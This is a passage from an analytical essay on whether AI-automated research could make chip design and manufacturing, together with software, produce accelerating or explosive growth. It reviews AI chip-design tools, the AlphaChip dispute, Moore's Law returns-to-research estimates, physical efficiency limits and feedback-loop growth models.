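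Agents may design better circuits if they start in a more abstract language than RTL. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that first described a circuit in such a language, used software to translate it into RTL, and then refined the result. Over 11 tasks, these circuits ran 2.6 times as fast, on average, as those that agents wrote directly in RTL. Agents produced both sets of circuits, so the speedup is not a gain over human engineers.

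A few AI-written circuits have gone into commercial chips. Google's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the best ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI. The new version had to pass verification before Google put it into an upcoming Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), its own AI chip.

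A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in TPU design. AlphaEvolve had also found better rules in two days for what a chip's fast memory should keep, a job that had taken people months. Google DeepMind calls one of AlphaEvolve's circuits counterintuitive and efficient but doesn't quantify the savings.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

AI has a longer history in physical layout, but there is a bitter argument over whether it works well. In 2020, Google researchers introduced AlphaChip, which decides where to put a chip's large blocks, such as its memory arrays. It starts with an empty grid, places one block at a time, and receives a score when the layout is complete. Shorter wires and less crowding earn a better score. Over many attempts, AlphaChip learns which placements score well, and training on older chips prepares it for new ones.

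According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip takes hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those that take people weeks or months. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that three successive generations of TPU used 10, 15 and 25 of its layouts. The paper also describes a blind study inside Google on 20 blocks. AlphaChip's layouts beat one commercial tool's on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another tool's on 15 and lost on 1. The other comparisons were ties.

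Outside researchers could not reproduce this advantage. AlphaChip did worse than older methods in the first tests that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues published (*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2023). Goldie and colleagues replied that the critics had skipped the practice stage, used a twentieth as many of the processes that gather experience, stopped training too early and tested on outdated chip technology. They compared skipping practice to judging AlphaGo on a version that had never seen a game of Go. *Nature*, which had published the original AlphaChip paper, investigated it and upheld it in 2024.

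Cheng and colleagues have since rerun their tests to answer these objections. They used the trained version of AlphaChip that Google had released, added designs in a modern 7-nanometre technology, and allowed far more computing power and twice the recommended training. They compared it with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries many random changes and mostly keeps those that help. Annealing produced shorter wiring in seven of nine cases, while AlphaChip did better on one important measure of timing in six of nine. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with large designs.

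The older methods also used much less computing time. On one test design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing used about 900, and a commercial tool used fewer than three.

The rerun addresses most of Google's technical objections, so the public evidence now favours the critics. But we can't tell from it how AlphaChip performs on Google's own chips, because Google has not released those designs. AlphaChip may be better on TPUs, where its training is most relevant, and worse elsewhere.

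Neither outcome would be much evidence for or against a chip explosion. In the critics' tests, the commercial tool placed the blocks in under two hours, and human experts took less than twelve hours. This step has little time left to save, so AI would mainly have to help by finding better layouts.

### A chip that AI helped to design

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a broader test of AI in chip design. It is meant for running finished language models, not training new ones. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design with help from the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) says its models sped up parts of the work and the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Leading-edge chips usually take two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño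 AI Chip*.

The nine months leave out some of the work. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring to the tape-out in November 2025. That is still very quick, but AI was only one of the reasons. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between its own hardware and software teams.

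According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the AI explored different ways to implement the design, shortened the cycle of measuring and verifying, and improved the arithmetic circuits. Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that AI shrank the matrix engine, which does most of the calculation, by 10% and another type of computing unit by 8%. A 10% reduction would let designers fit about 11% more matrix hardware into the same area, which is a useful gain for one generation of chips but far from a doubling.

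OpenAI measured its Jalapeño chip doing 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, though OpenAI supplied the numbers. They think Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are a fairer comparison, because Rubin and Jalapeño both use the latest type of memory. Jalapeño still did more work per watt than Rubin, but about the same amount per dollar. Part of Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell probably comes from better memory, which OpenAI bought from a manufacturer.

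The project probably understates what AI can do now, because the team finished the design in 2025 using that year's models. Newer models have since written some of the programs that run on the chip. For selected parts of one language model, the AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts. This speedup came within months, and although it is a software gain, it also makes the hardware more valuable.

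Many companies now sell AI for chip design, but most of their claims are still announcements. Synopsys, one of the three companies that dominate chip design software, has announced seven specialised agents and plans to make them generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). The start-up Cognichip says its program can cut design times from months to days (Tom's Hardware, *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*).

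Investors take the idea of a loop between AI and chips seriously. The team behind AlphaChip founded Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion, according to Huxiu. Agentrys, whose founder led an earlier AI project for chip engineers at Nvidia, wants its agents to go back and forth between revising a chip's circuit code and its physical layout until the design meets its targets. ChipAgents says that more than 120 semiconductor companies have deployed its product. These figures show demand for the tools, but they don't measure how much better the resulting chips are or how much sooner they arrive.

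### Process, machines and materials

AI could also help with the research in fabs and laboratories. Some of that research is already computational. Lithography engineers calculate how to distort the pattern on a mask, the stencil that shapes the light, so that the right shape appears on the wafer. Process engineers use statistical models to find defects and notice when a machine is drifting out of adjustment. Better AI could do these calculations faster, choose more informative experiments and suggest new materials.

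A process engineer still has to run wafers through the machines to learn whether a new step works at high volume. A change that improves one layer of the chip may spoil another, and a simulation may miss the interaction. More AI researchers could plan better tests, but they would share the same test wafers and machines. Similarly, a shortage of chips for experiments could stall software research.

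Outsiders also know much less about AI's role here than in design, because chipmakers closely guard their process recipes. The progress of coding agents is a poor guide to that role, since an agent that writes excellent RTL may have learned little about why a chemical coating fails.

### Why AI would probably automate software first

An AI company can train AI systems to do research using a nearly complete record of its own work. The record of work on chips is split among designers, toolmakers, fabs and their suppliers. Huxiu considers getting this data the main barrier for newcomers. It says start-ups that design their own chips have particular trouble because established chip companies see them as competitors.

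Some of the knowledge isn't recorded anywhere, because specialists pass it on from master to apprentice. An experienced engineer may know which machine settings tend to cause trouble without having written down why. AI would have to learn this by watching engineers work or rediscover it through experiments.

Chip research is also more varied than software research. A coding agent can use much the same skills on a training program as on a data pipeline. Chip research includes logic, optics, chemistry, heat flow and mechanical engineering, so skill in one area helps less in the others.

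Feedback is also slower for chips than for software. Many software changes take minutes to test, but in the study by Wang and colleagues, a full check of one fairly small design took 162 minutes, so an agent with twelve hours had time for at most four. A change that looks good in the circuit code may also prove worse after layout, and finding that out can take days. Tests that need wafers take even longer.

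Finally, AI might be able to do a chip task long before companies let it, because mistakes are expensive and chip companies adopt new tools cautiously. Huxiu describes a typical trial in which fewer than ten people use four or five licences for 12 to 18 months before the company decides whether to expand. Goldie and colleagues say that even inside Google, they had to work for a long time to win the TPU team's trust after AlphaChip was already beating human experts on the team's metrics.

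### Why the gap could be short

All these obstacles are weaker in design than in manufacturing. RTL is code, and the agents Wang and colleagues tested were built on general-purpose models. If such models keep getting better at coding in general, they should also get better at circuit design, without a separate research programme for each task.

AI companies are also getting the missing data. Google has designed its own chips for years, OpenAI is already working on its second and third generations, and Anthropic is hiring a chip team. In September 2026 OpenAI and Synopsys announced a model that will learn to operate Synopsys's design tools, Huxiu reports. Each run of those tools produces a result that OpenAI can use for training. The deal does not include chip companies' experience from real tape-outs, so to get that, OpenAI would still need their cooperation or more chips of its own.

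Finished designs may hold some of the knowledge that experts never wrote down. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) says that a simple score is a poor measure of a layout, because a good layout depends on many things, such as power delivery and electrical behaviour. It proposes having AI infer what experts value from their past layouts. If this works for other tasks, a company with a large archive of designs could use it to teach an AI system much of what an apprentice would learn.

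A fizzle would help shorten the gap, because AI companies could then move AI researchers from software to chips while giving up little. Huxiu puts the annual wage bill for chip design at more than $80 billion. At an assumed $200,000 per engineer, that is about 400,000 people, or 2% of the 20 million human-equivalent researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI's chips could support. There would be enough AI researchers for the work, though they would need chip skills.

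For these reasons, AI could automate chip design a year or two after it automates software, or sooner if AI companies design more of their own chips. The delay before AI automates process and lithography research is harder to guess, because it depends on AI's access to laboratories as well as its ability.

### How much AI could do now

Economic models of the chip loop depend on the automation share (f), the fraction of a field's tasks that AI does in place of people. Nobody has a good measure of f for chip research. Benchmark success rates are no substitute, because an engineer who has to check every AI design saves much less time than those rates suggest.

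The estimates of where design time goes give a rough upper limit on how much AI could help in part of the field. If AI did all the RTL writing and verification instantly, engineers would still have to do the other 15% of the engineering work, so the same number of engineers could design nearly seven times as many chips. But each chip would still take 10 to 12 months, about half the current two-year cycle, because RTL writing and verification account for only 12 to 14 months of it. Today's agents are well short of that limit. They do useful parts of many design tasks, but their failures on retesting show that they still need people, or much stronger automatic checks, to catch their errors.

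A low f might still matter if AI fully automates other research. In the 2026 simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth still becomes singular within six years. AI may already do 5% of the tasks in chip design, but it may not in process or materials research. The 5% is an assumption, not an estimate of what AI can do in those fields.

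## Would more research still produce much better chips?

Even if AI could do all the research on chips, it would not cause an explosion unless that research still made chips much better. History is encouraging, because research has improved chips far faster than almost any other technology. But most of that improvement came from shrinking transistors, which cannot shrink much further.

### Five doublings for one

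The standard estimate comes from an economics paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares the pace of Moore's Law with the research behind it. The paper measures progress by the number of transistors on a computer's main processor, which doubled about every two years, or grew by 35% a year, compounded continuously.

In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measure research effort by dividing the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. The economists drew a gloomy conclusion because the industry needed this increase to keep up the same percentage growth.

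The same data imply very high returns. Research effort doubled a little more than four times over those 43 years, while the transistor count doubled between 21 and 22 times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of the transistor count.

The model behind the estimate gives the same number. Let A be chip performance, S the research done in a year and R all the research so far. The growth rate of A is proportional to S × A^(−β), where β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Summed over time, this makes A proportional to R^(1/β), so r equals 1/β. For Moore's Law, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, so r is about 5.

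With an r of 5, each doubling of performance takes about 15% more research than the one before, so progress would slow if the number of human researchers stayed fixed. But if AI did all the research, each doubling would also double the number of researchers once the new chips were running. The next doubling would then take a little over half as long, which is close to the halving in Solomonoff's toy model.

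In their 2026 simulation of linked research fields, Davidson and colleagues use slightly different figures for chips. Performance improves by about 37% a year and the number of researchers grows by 7.4% a year, which again gives an r of about 5. They use an r of about 1 for software and 0.32 for the whole economy. Farming has even lower returns, with estimates of β for corn, wheat and soybean yields between 3.7 and 7.2, so r is between about 0.14 and 0.27.

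Geometry explains part of the difference. When engineers halve the width and length of a transistor, four times as many fit in the same area. Plant breeders have no similar advantage, and chip researchers will lose this one when transistors stop shrinking.

### Whose research counts

The estimate of r depends on which research counts as work on chips. Intel, for example, earned 75% of its patents in semiconductors in 1970 but only 8% by 2010, so counting its whole research budget exaggerates the growth in relevant effort. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of counting, and each implies a different r:

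| Research included | Yearly growth in effort | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Only the semiconductor share of each firm's research, judged by its patents | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| The headline measure | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| A broad measure, with conglomerates and memory-chip makers at half weight | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel's semiconductor research alone | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel figure is the least informative. In 1971 Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research and could draw on everyone else's, so its own budget is a poor measure of what the early progress cost.

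The best-known critique of the estimate would raise r. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that the 18-fold rise in effort may be far too high. Much semiconductor research now goes into products such as solar cells and sensors. The average chip researcher may also be less talented than in the 1970s, because the most gifted people have moved to software. With a few such assumptions, they turn the 18-fold rise into a halving. They find this result hard to believe and offer it only to show how fragile the original figure is. But even if relevant effort rose fourfold, the same progress would imply an r of about 11.

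Their other main complaint is about the meaning of "idea". If an idea adds a fixed percentage to the transistor count, researchers became 18 times less productive. If it adds a fixed number of transistors, they became about 64,000 times more productive. The definition matters a good deal for the paper's title, but it doesn't affect r, which compares total research with the resulting performance.

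Correcting one bias does lower the estimate of r. Comparing yearly growth rates works only if research had already been growing at the same rate for a long time before 1971, in which case the stock of earlier research would have equalled about 15 years of work at the 1971 level. But the integrated circuit was only about a dozen years old in 1971, so the true stock may have been smaller. If it was half as large, cumulative research grew about 35-fold by 2014 rather than 18-fold, and r was closer to 4.

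### What counts as a better chip

AI developers pay for calculations, and transistor counts are only a rough guide to how many they get. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* tracks how many calculations per second a dollar buys on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. This number doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine learning researchers typically used, and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs at any given time. If research effort grew by 7.4% a year, these rates give r values of 4.5 and 3.2, respectively.

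More recent forecasts of AI computing power use a similar pace, with performance per dollar rising about 1.4-fold a year, so this measure shows no sign of collapse. But the returns to chip research may still have fallen if that research is growing faster than before. If the AI boom has made it grow by 15% a year, for example, the same progress implies an r of only about 2.2.

Performance per dollar also depends on what chip companies charge. When Nvidia raises its profit margin, a dollar buys less computing even if the engineering has improved as fast as ever.

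Performance per watt avoids that problem. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that modern processors do roughly a quadrillion times as many computations per unit of energy as the 1946 electronic computer ENIAC. That is about 50 doublings in 77 years, or one every year and a half. However, performance per watt can diverge from performance per dollar. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip did more work per watt than Nvidia's Rubin but about the same amount per dollar.

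Simple measures of speed can also miss improvements that matter for AI. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* leaves out tensor cores, the parts of a GPU specialised for matrix multiplication. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a forum post, describes how Nvidia now runs a language model on two groups of GPUs, one for the phase that needs the most calculation and one for the phase that needs the most memory. Both groups then spend less time idle, although no chip's peak speed has changed.

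Some of these corrections raise r and others lower it, and most leave it between about 3 and 7. Only a much larger error would bring the historical estimate below 1.

### From 5 to 4

The historical r comes from a period when people, laboratories and budgets grew together. A chip loop would add AI researchers much faster than laboratories, and those researchers would also improve. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore adjust r three times.

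The first adjustment lowers the estimate from five doublings of chip performance per doubling of research to three, so that it counts only the thinking. Bloom and colleagues measured all research spending, part of which paid for equipment and materials. If thinking accounts for about 60% of the result, doubling the thinking while the equipment stays the same produces only three doublings of performance.

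This step is the weakest, because the 60% would not stay constant. Each extra researcher contributes less when more of them share the same test wafers and machines. The formula used earlier for software experiments, in which ρ sets how easily one input can replace another, gives a rough estimate of this effect. With thinking weighted at 60% and ρ at −0.2, the returns to thinking alone drop below 1 once the research workforce has grown about 8,000-fold with no new equipment. With ρ at −1, they drop below 1 once the workforce has grown only sixfold.

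Nobody has a firm value of ρ for chip research. It is probably closer to zero in circuit design, where the experiments are mostly simulations, than in manufacturing. Chip companies could also buy more equipment, which would let the returns recover towards 5. An r of 3 is therefore reasonable for the early part of an acceleration, or for a longer one if equipment spending at least partly keeps up.

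The second adjustment doubles r from 3 to 6, because better chips make AIs more capable as well as more numerous. It assumes that doubling chip performance is worth as much as quadrupling the number of researchers, rather than doubling it. Adjusting r upward is surely right, since no number of copies of GPT-3 could do what a current model does in circuit design.

The size of the effect is a guess, and it is partly offset because more capable models run in fewer copies. Under a common recipe for training language models, a model trained with four times the computing power is about twice as large, so each copy needs about twice as much computing power to run. Chips that are four times as good can then run only about twice as many copies, when they could have run four times as many of the smaller model. The larger model is a net gain only if its extra ability outweighs having half as many copies.

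Finally, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill lower r from 6 to about 4, because the easiest improvements will run out as chips approach their physical limits. If r fell steadily from 6 to zero at the limit, it would average 4 over the first two thirds of the doublings. An r of 4 would therefore be too high for the last third, and r would be below 1 for the last sixth.

A more cautious person could start from the slower trend for top GPUs and leave out the gain in capability altogether:

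| Step | Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill | A cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Historical returns | 5 | 3.2 |
| Count only the thinking | 3 | 1.9 |
| Better chips make AI more capable | 6 | 1.9 |
| Easy gains run out | 4 | 1.3 |

Even the cautious version gives 1.3, which is above 1, so the loop could accelerate without the doubling in the second adjustment. But a shortage of equipment could easily bring that number down to 1 or lower.

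### Would AI get the same returns as people?

Human effort in chip research grew by about 7% a year, slowly enough for companies to train newcomers and divide up the work. AI could multiply the workforce within months. Bloom and colleagues point out that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work, especially when their number doubles in a single year rather than growing gradually. If a sudden doubling of AI researchers were worth half as much as a gradual doubling of human ones, an r of 4 would become 2.

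A second difference between the two workforces is that, over those decades, chip researchers drew on advances in chemistry, optics and software from outside the industry. In the data, the resulting progress counts as the chip researchers' work, so r looks higher than it would be for AI that works on chips alone. This overestimate would be smaller if AI were also speeding up those other fields.

One AI system could study circuit design, materials and manufacturing together, whereas human specialists mostly know one of them. Some gains in chips come from changing several of these at once, and companies find such projects hard to organise. The historical data include no workforce like this, so they can't be used to reliably estimate how large the advantage would be.

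None of these effects has been measured well. They are reasons to widen the range around 4 in both directions, though I see more ways for a sudden expansion to fall short of the long-run average than to beat it.

### Rough odds

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate about a 65% chance that the chip technology loop could sustain acceleration by itself, compared with Forethought's 50% for software alone and 75% for the two loops together. The 65% is also a judgement. An r of 4, taken at face value, would justify much more confidence, but the lower figure allows for the possibility that the adjustments are wrong.

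The odds also imply that if a software-only explosion fizzles because software alone can't sustain acceleration, there is about an even chance that adding chips would produce it. The 75% chance for software and chips together includes the 50% of cases in which software alone is enough. The other 25 percentage points come from the half of cases in which software alone falls short.

That is lower than the 65% for chips in general, even though software would still contribute something. On these numbers, a failed software explosion lowers the odds for chips too, which makes sense if some causes of failure would hold back both software and chips.

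### A past average near the end of a paradigm

An r of 5 is an average over a period when the industry had one very productive way to improve chips, which was to shrink transistors. *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates that shrinking will probably end by the time a transistor's key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, the width of a few atoms. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that Moore's Law has already stalled by some measures and will soon run into fundamental limits by others.

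People have predicted the end of Moore's Law many times. Bloom and colleagues mention talk of a slowdown and add that "there always seems to be such discussion!" The failure of earlier predictions is weak evidence against a slowdown now, because transistors are much closer to the size of atoms than they were in 1990.

A better reply is that computing has switched to new technologies before. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post, updates a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and finds that calculations per dollar rose continuously from 1900 to 2023. During that time, computers went from mechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. An economist who studied only vacuum tubes in 1945 would have badly underestimated later progress.

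Guzey and colleagues make the same objection to studying any single technology, and add that nobody knew in advance that transistors would replace everything before them. Today's chips could likewise have a successor that nobody foresees, or none at all. The chart shows that a successor arrived in time on each earlier occasion, but so few cases don't guarantee another.

The current alternatives to conventional chips are not obviously ready. The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* dismisses superconducting computers because their components are larger than ordinary ones and need very low temperatures. It says quantum computers will probably offer small speedups on a few useful problems and are unlikely to become cost-effective for general computing. A large AI workforce might find a better alternative or make one of these practical, but the returns to that search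 could be very different from the returns to shrinking transistors.

### How much room is left

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that the energy efficiency of chips, measured in calculations per joule, could improve by about two orders of magnitude within today's paradigm and by about six as chips approach a thermodynamic limit. They describe the work as a rough research note and have limited confidence in it.

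Today's chips use CMOS, the standard way of building circuits from pairs of silicon transistors. A CMOS processor loses energy in three main ways: transistors switch, wires charge and discharge, and some current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy a calculation could need for each, then added these up to find the limit of CMOS. They found room for a further 50- to 1,000-fold improvement in energy efficiency, with a central estimate of about 200-fold.

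If efficiency has risen by about 40% a year since December 2023, chipmakers have already achieved a 2.7-fold gain, which leaves room for about another 70-fold. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) also describes conventional CMOS as fast approaching its practical limits.

The more distant limit, identified by the physicist Rolf Landauer, is the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases a bit. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. This reduces the disorder inside the computer, so the second law of thermodynamics requires the released heat to add at least as much disorder to the surroundings. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature.

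Ordinary logic erases bits constantly. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four input pairs, so nobody can tell from a 0 which pair went in.

Estimates of how far chips are from Landauer's limit range from about three orders of magnitude to six, mostly because they measure different things. The lower estimate, from the forum post *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, is based on the energy a single transistor needs to switch. But one calculation involves many transistors and the wires between them. The figures of Ho and colleagues imply that a 2023 processor used as much energy on one four-bit calculation as the limit requires for erasing about 15 million bits. If the calculation needs to erase only about ten bits, there is room for about a millionfold improvement, which matches the higher estimate.

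No practical chip could use all of that room for improvement. *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation* (Potapov, 2026) stresses that Landauer's figure assumes infinitely slow operation, and a computer that has to finish on time must waste more energy. Bits also need enough energy to be distinguishable from thermal noise. For reliable logic, the minimum is probably nearer 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 35 times Landauer's figure. That would cut the room for improvement from six orders of magnitude to about four and a half.

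Reversible computing could in principle avoid Landauer's minimum, which applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards. In practice, engineers would raise and lower the voltages gradually and recover most of the energy instead of turning it into heat. Slower switching wastes less energy, but a developer then needs more chips to do the same work in the same time.

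*Semiconductors will see an end of history* argues that reversible computing is more promising in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to get rid of. On Earth, it says, more complicated designs and harder error correction would cancel much of the benefit. Reversible computing would therefore help most if energy, rather than the cost of chips, were the main constraint on AI.

### What the room is worth

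At Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's rate of three orders of magnitude of effective compute per jump the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4, and with developers' energy supply and software unchanged, the room in chips converts as follows:

| Limit | Improvement over chips of 2023 | GPT-sized jumps |
|---|---|---|
| CMOS, low estimate | 50-fold | A little over half |
| CMOS, central estimate | 200-fold | About three quarters |
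| CMOS, high estimate | 1,000-fold | One |
| Reliable logic in a new paradigm | About 30,000-fold | One and a half |
| Landauer's limit | About 1,000,000-fold | Two |

The conversion rate is very uncertain. Asterisk gives very uneven increases in computing power between successive GPT models, so three orders of magnitude is at best an average over a few irregular steps. The next jump may not require the same increase in computing power as the last. For AI that already does the work of expert researchers, one more jump could matter far more than it did for GPT-3, or less if the remaining problems depend on experiments.

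The remaining room for efficiency gains also determines how long the chip loop could keep accelerating. Suppose r starts at 6 and falls steadily to zero at the limit. Acceleration would end when r fell below 1, after five sixths of the doublings. Chips would then be about 46 times as efficient as at the start if there were two orders of magnitude of room, or 100,000 times as efficient if there were six. High returns would therefore let the chip loop accelerate for longer than the software loop would with its median r of 1.2, but within CMOS the acceleration would end before a single GPT-sized jump.

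The later AI takes over chip research, the less room CMOS will have left to improve. Human researchers improving chips by 40% a year would use up the remaining two orders of magnitude in about 14 years. If AI took over after ten of those years, CMOS would have only about a 3.5-fold improvement left, and the chip loop would depend on a new paradigm almost from the start.

Besides improving energy efficiency, chip research could make manufacturing cheaper. Developers could then buy more chips for the same money, even if each chip used as much power as before. Physics sets no limit on chip prices comparable to its limit on energy efficiency. But the extra chips would need more electricity, so the energy limit would eventually matter again.

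## Can two loops accelerate together when the software loop cannot do so alone?

Progress in software and chips might accelerate together even if software progress could not accelerate alone, because each field gets help from the other that its own discoveries could not provide.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues work out when that help is enough. Their model is an innovation network, a set of research fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive.

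### Two fields that help each other

The simplest network has two fields, software and chips. Let S be software efficiency and H be chip performance. If the number of chips stays the same, the AI workforce is proportional to S × H.

When AI does a share f of a field's research tasks and people do the rest, research effort in that field is proportional to (S × H)^f. If f is 0.1, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by 7%. Improvements get harder to find at a rate β, which equals 1/r. Software's growth rate is therefore proportional to (S × H)^f / S^β, and that of chips to (S × H)^f / H^β. Each field has its own f and β.

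Better software therefore has two opposite effects on software research. It enlarges the AI workforce, with strength f, and it uses up the easy improvements, with strength β. If f is larger, software progress accelerates by itself. If β is larger, software progress slows unless better chips make up for the difference, β − f.

When both fields have a drag, they accelerate together if the product of the help they give each other exceeds the product of their drags. Here is an example in which AI does all software research but only a tenth of chip research:

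| | Software | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 0.6 | 5 |
| How fast improvements get harder (β) | 1.67 | 0.2 |
| AI's share of research tasks (f) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Drag (β − f) | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| Help from the other field (f) | 1 | 0.1 |

The product of the help terms is 0.1, which is larger than the product of the drags, 0.067, so the two fields accelerate together although neither could do so alone. If AI did only 5% of chip research, the product of the help terms would be 0.05, smaller than the product of the drags, 0.1, and progress would slow down.

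The condition simplifies to f × r for software plus f × r for chips being greater than 1. In the example, each doubling of the AI workforce eventually leads to 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance. Together these produce 1.1 further doublings of the workforce, which is more than the initial one.

The two loops can accelerate together only if each speeds up the other. If only human engineers improved chips, their work would still speed up software research, but better software would not improve chips.

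Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general version of the same rule. They multiply the strengths of the links around each feedback loop and add the products. Several loops can therefore pass the threshold together even if each is too weak by itself.

### How new chips restart software

Suppose AI does all software research, r is 0.6, and software's growth has slowed to 10% a year, compounded continuously. Developers then replace their chips with ones ten times as good. The AI workforce grows tenfold, so software's growth rate jumps to 100% a year.

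Growth then slows again as improvements get harder to find, but software is five times as efficient within three years. Nearly 14 years after the new chips arrived, growth is back down to 10% a year and software is 32 times as efficient. On the old chips, it would have become less than three times as efficient in the same period.

Those software gains then help chip research. With chips 10 times as good and software 32 times as efficient, the AI workforce is about 320 times as large. If AI does 10% of chip research, research effort on chips rises about 1.8-fold, which at an r of 5 eventually leads to an 18-fold improvement in chips. This is larger than the tenfold improvement that started the round, so the next round will be bigger still. If AI did 8% of chip research, the new improvement would also be tenfold, and with any smaller share each round would be weaker than the last.

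In practice, new chips arrive continually. If computing power grows steadily and AI does all software research, software's growth rate settles at r/(1 − r) times that of computing power, which is 1.5 times for an r of 0.6. If computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, software would then become about six times as efficient every year. With an r of 0.3, it would become only about 1.7 times as efficient every year.

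A fizzle therefore might not cause a lull. Software efficiency has recently grown roughly threefold a year, and the same arithmetic gives at least that pace if r is above about a half and the stock of chips keeps growing as it has. Progress would slow noticeably only if r were lower, software were close to its ceiling, or companies bought fewer chips. This calculation assumes that AI companies can use every extra researcher productively.

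New chips would help less if AI still couldn't do some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress on a fixed stock of chips and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. In this model, capability and efficiency must both improve quickly for a software explosion to happen. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold up progress, while developers have to spread the same computing power over more tasks if only capability improves.

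Tadepalli estimates the returns to research at 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both must exceed 1 for a software explosion, which occurs in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

That pattern favours a restart, because better chips can make up for slow gains in efficiency. Both increase the amount of research AI can do. If capability were the weaker of the two, running more copies would achieve little, and a restart would depend on using the new chips to train more capable models. Tadepalli's model doesn't include training, so it can't show how well that would work.

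### Adding the rest of the economy

The full model of Davidson and colleagues includes a second, economic feedback loop. AI helps the economy produce more, and a richer economy can buy more chips to run more AI. With their calibration, growth becomes explosive when

1 × f(software) + 5 × f(chips) + 0.53 × f(general research) + 1 × f(output) > 1.

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in that part of the economy. The number in front of it is how many times the AI workforce would eventually double, through that part alone, as a result of one initial doubling if AI did all the tasks there.

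For software and chips, these numbers are the returns to research. The 5 for chips comes from the history of Moore's Law, and the 1 for software means it is right at the threshold.

General research means research in the rest of the economy, where r is only about 0.32. Its effect is larger because economic growth pays for more machines and buildings, which raise output further. If labour earns about 60% of income, a 1% rise in productivity eventually raises output by about 1.7%, and 0.32 × 1.7 is about 0.53.

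Output means the ordinary production of goods and services. If AI did all the work, doubling the AI workforce would double output once the economy had built enough machines and buildings to match. Twice the output could buy twice as many chips, so the coefficient is 1.

The condition gives a threshold for any combination of fields. The last column shows how much the thresholds depend on the returns to chip research, by replacing the historical 5 with the cautious estimate of 1.3:

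| Where AI does the same share of tasks | Share needed if r for chips is 5 | Share needed if r for chips is 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | About 100% | About 100% |
| Chip research only | 20% | 77% |
| Software and chip research | 17% | 43% |
| All four parts of the economy | 13% | 26% |

With the historical value, chips account for most of the result. Adding software research to chip research lowers the threshold only from 20% to 17%. With the cautious value, the two fields matter about equally, and AI has to do nearly half the research in both.

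*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, says that automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. Under the calibrated condition, the ratio is five. A ratio of about ten fits a comparison of chip research with general research instead, since 5/0.53 is 9.4.

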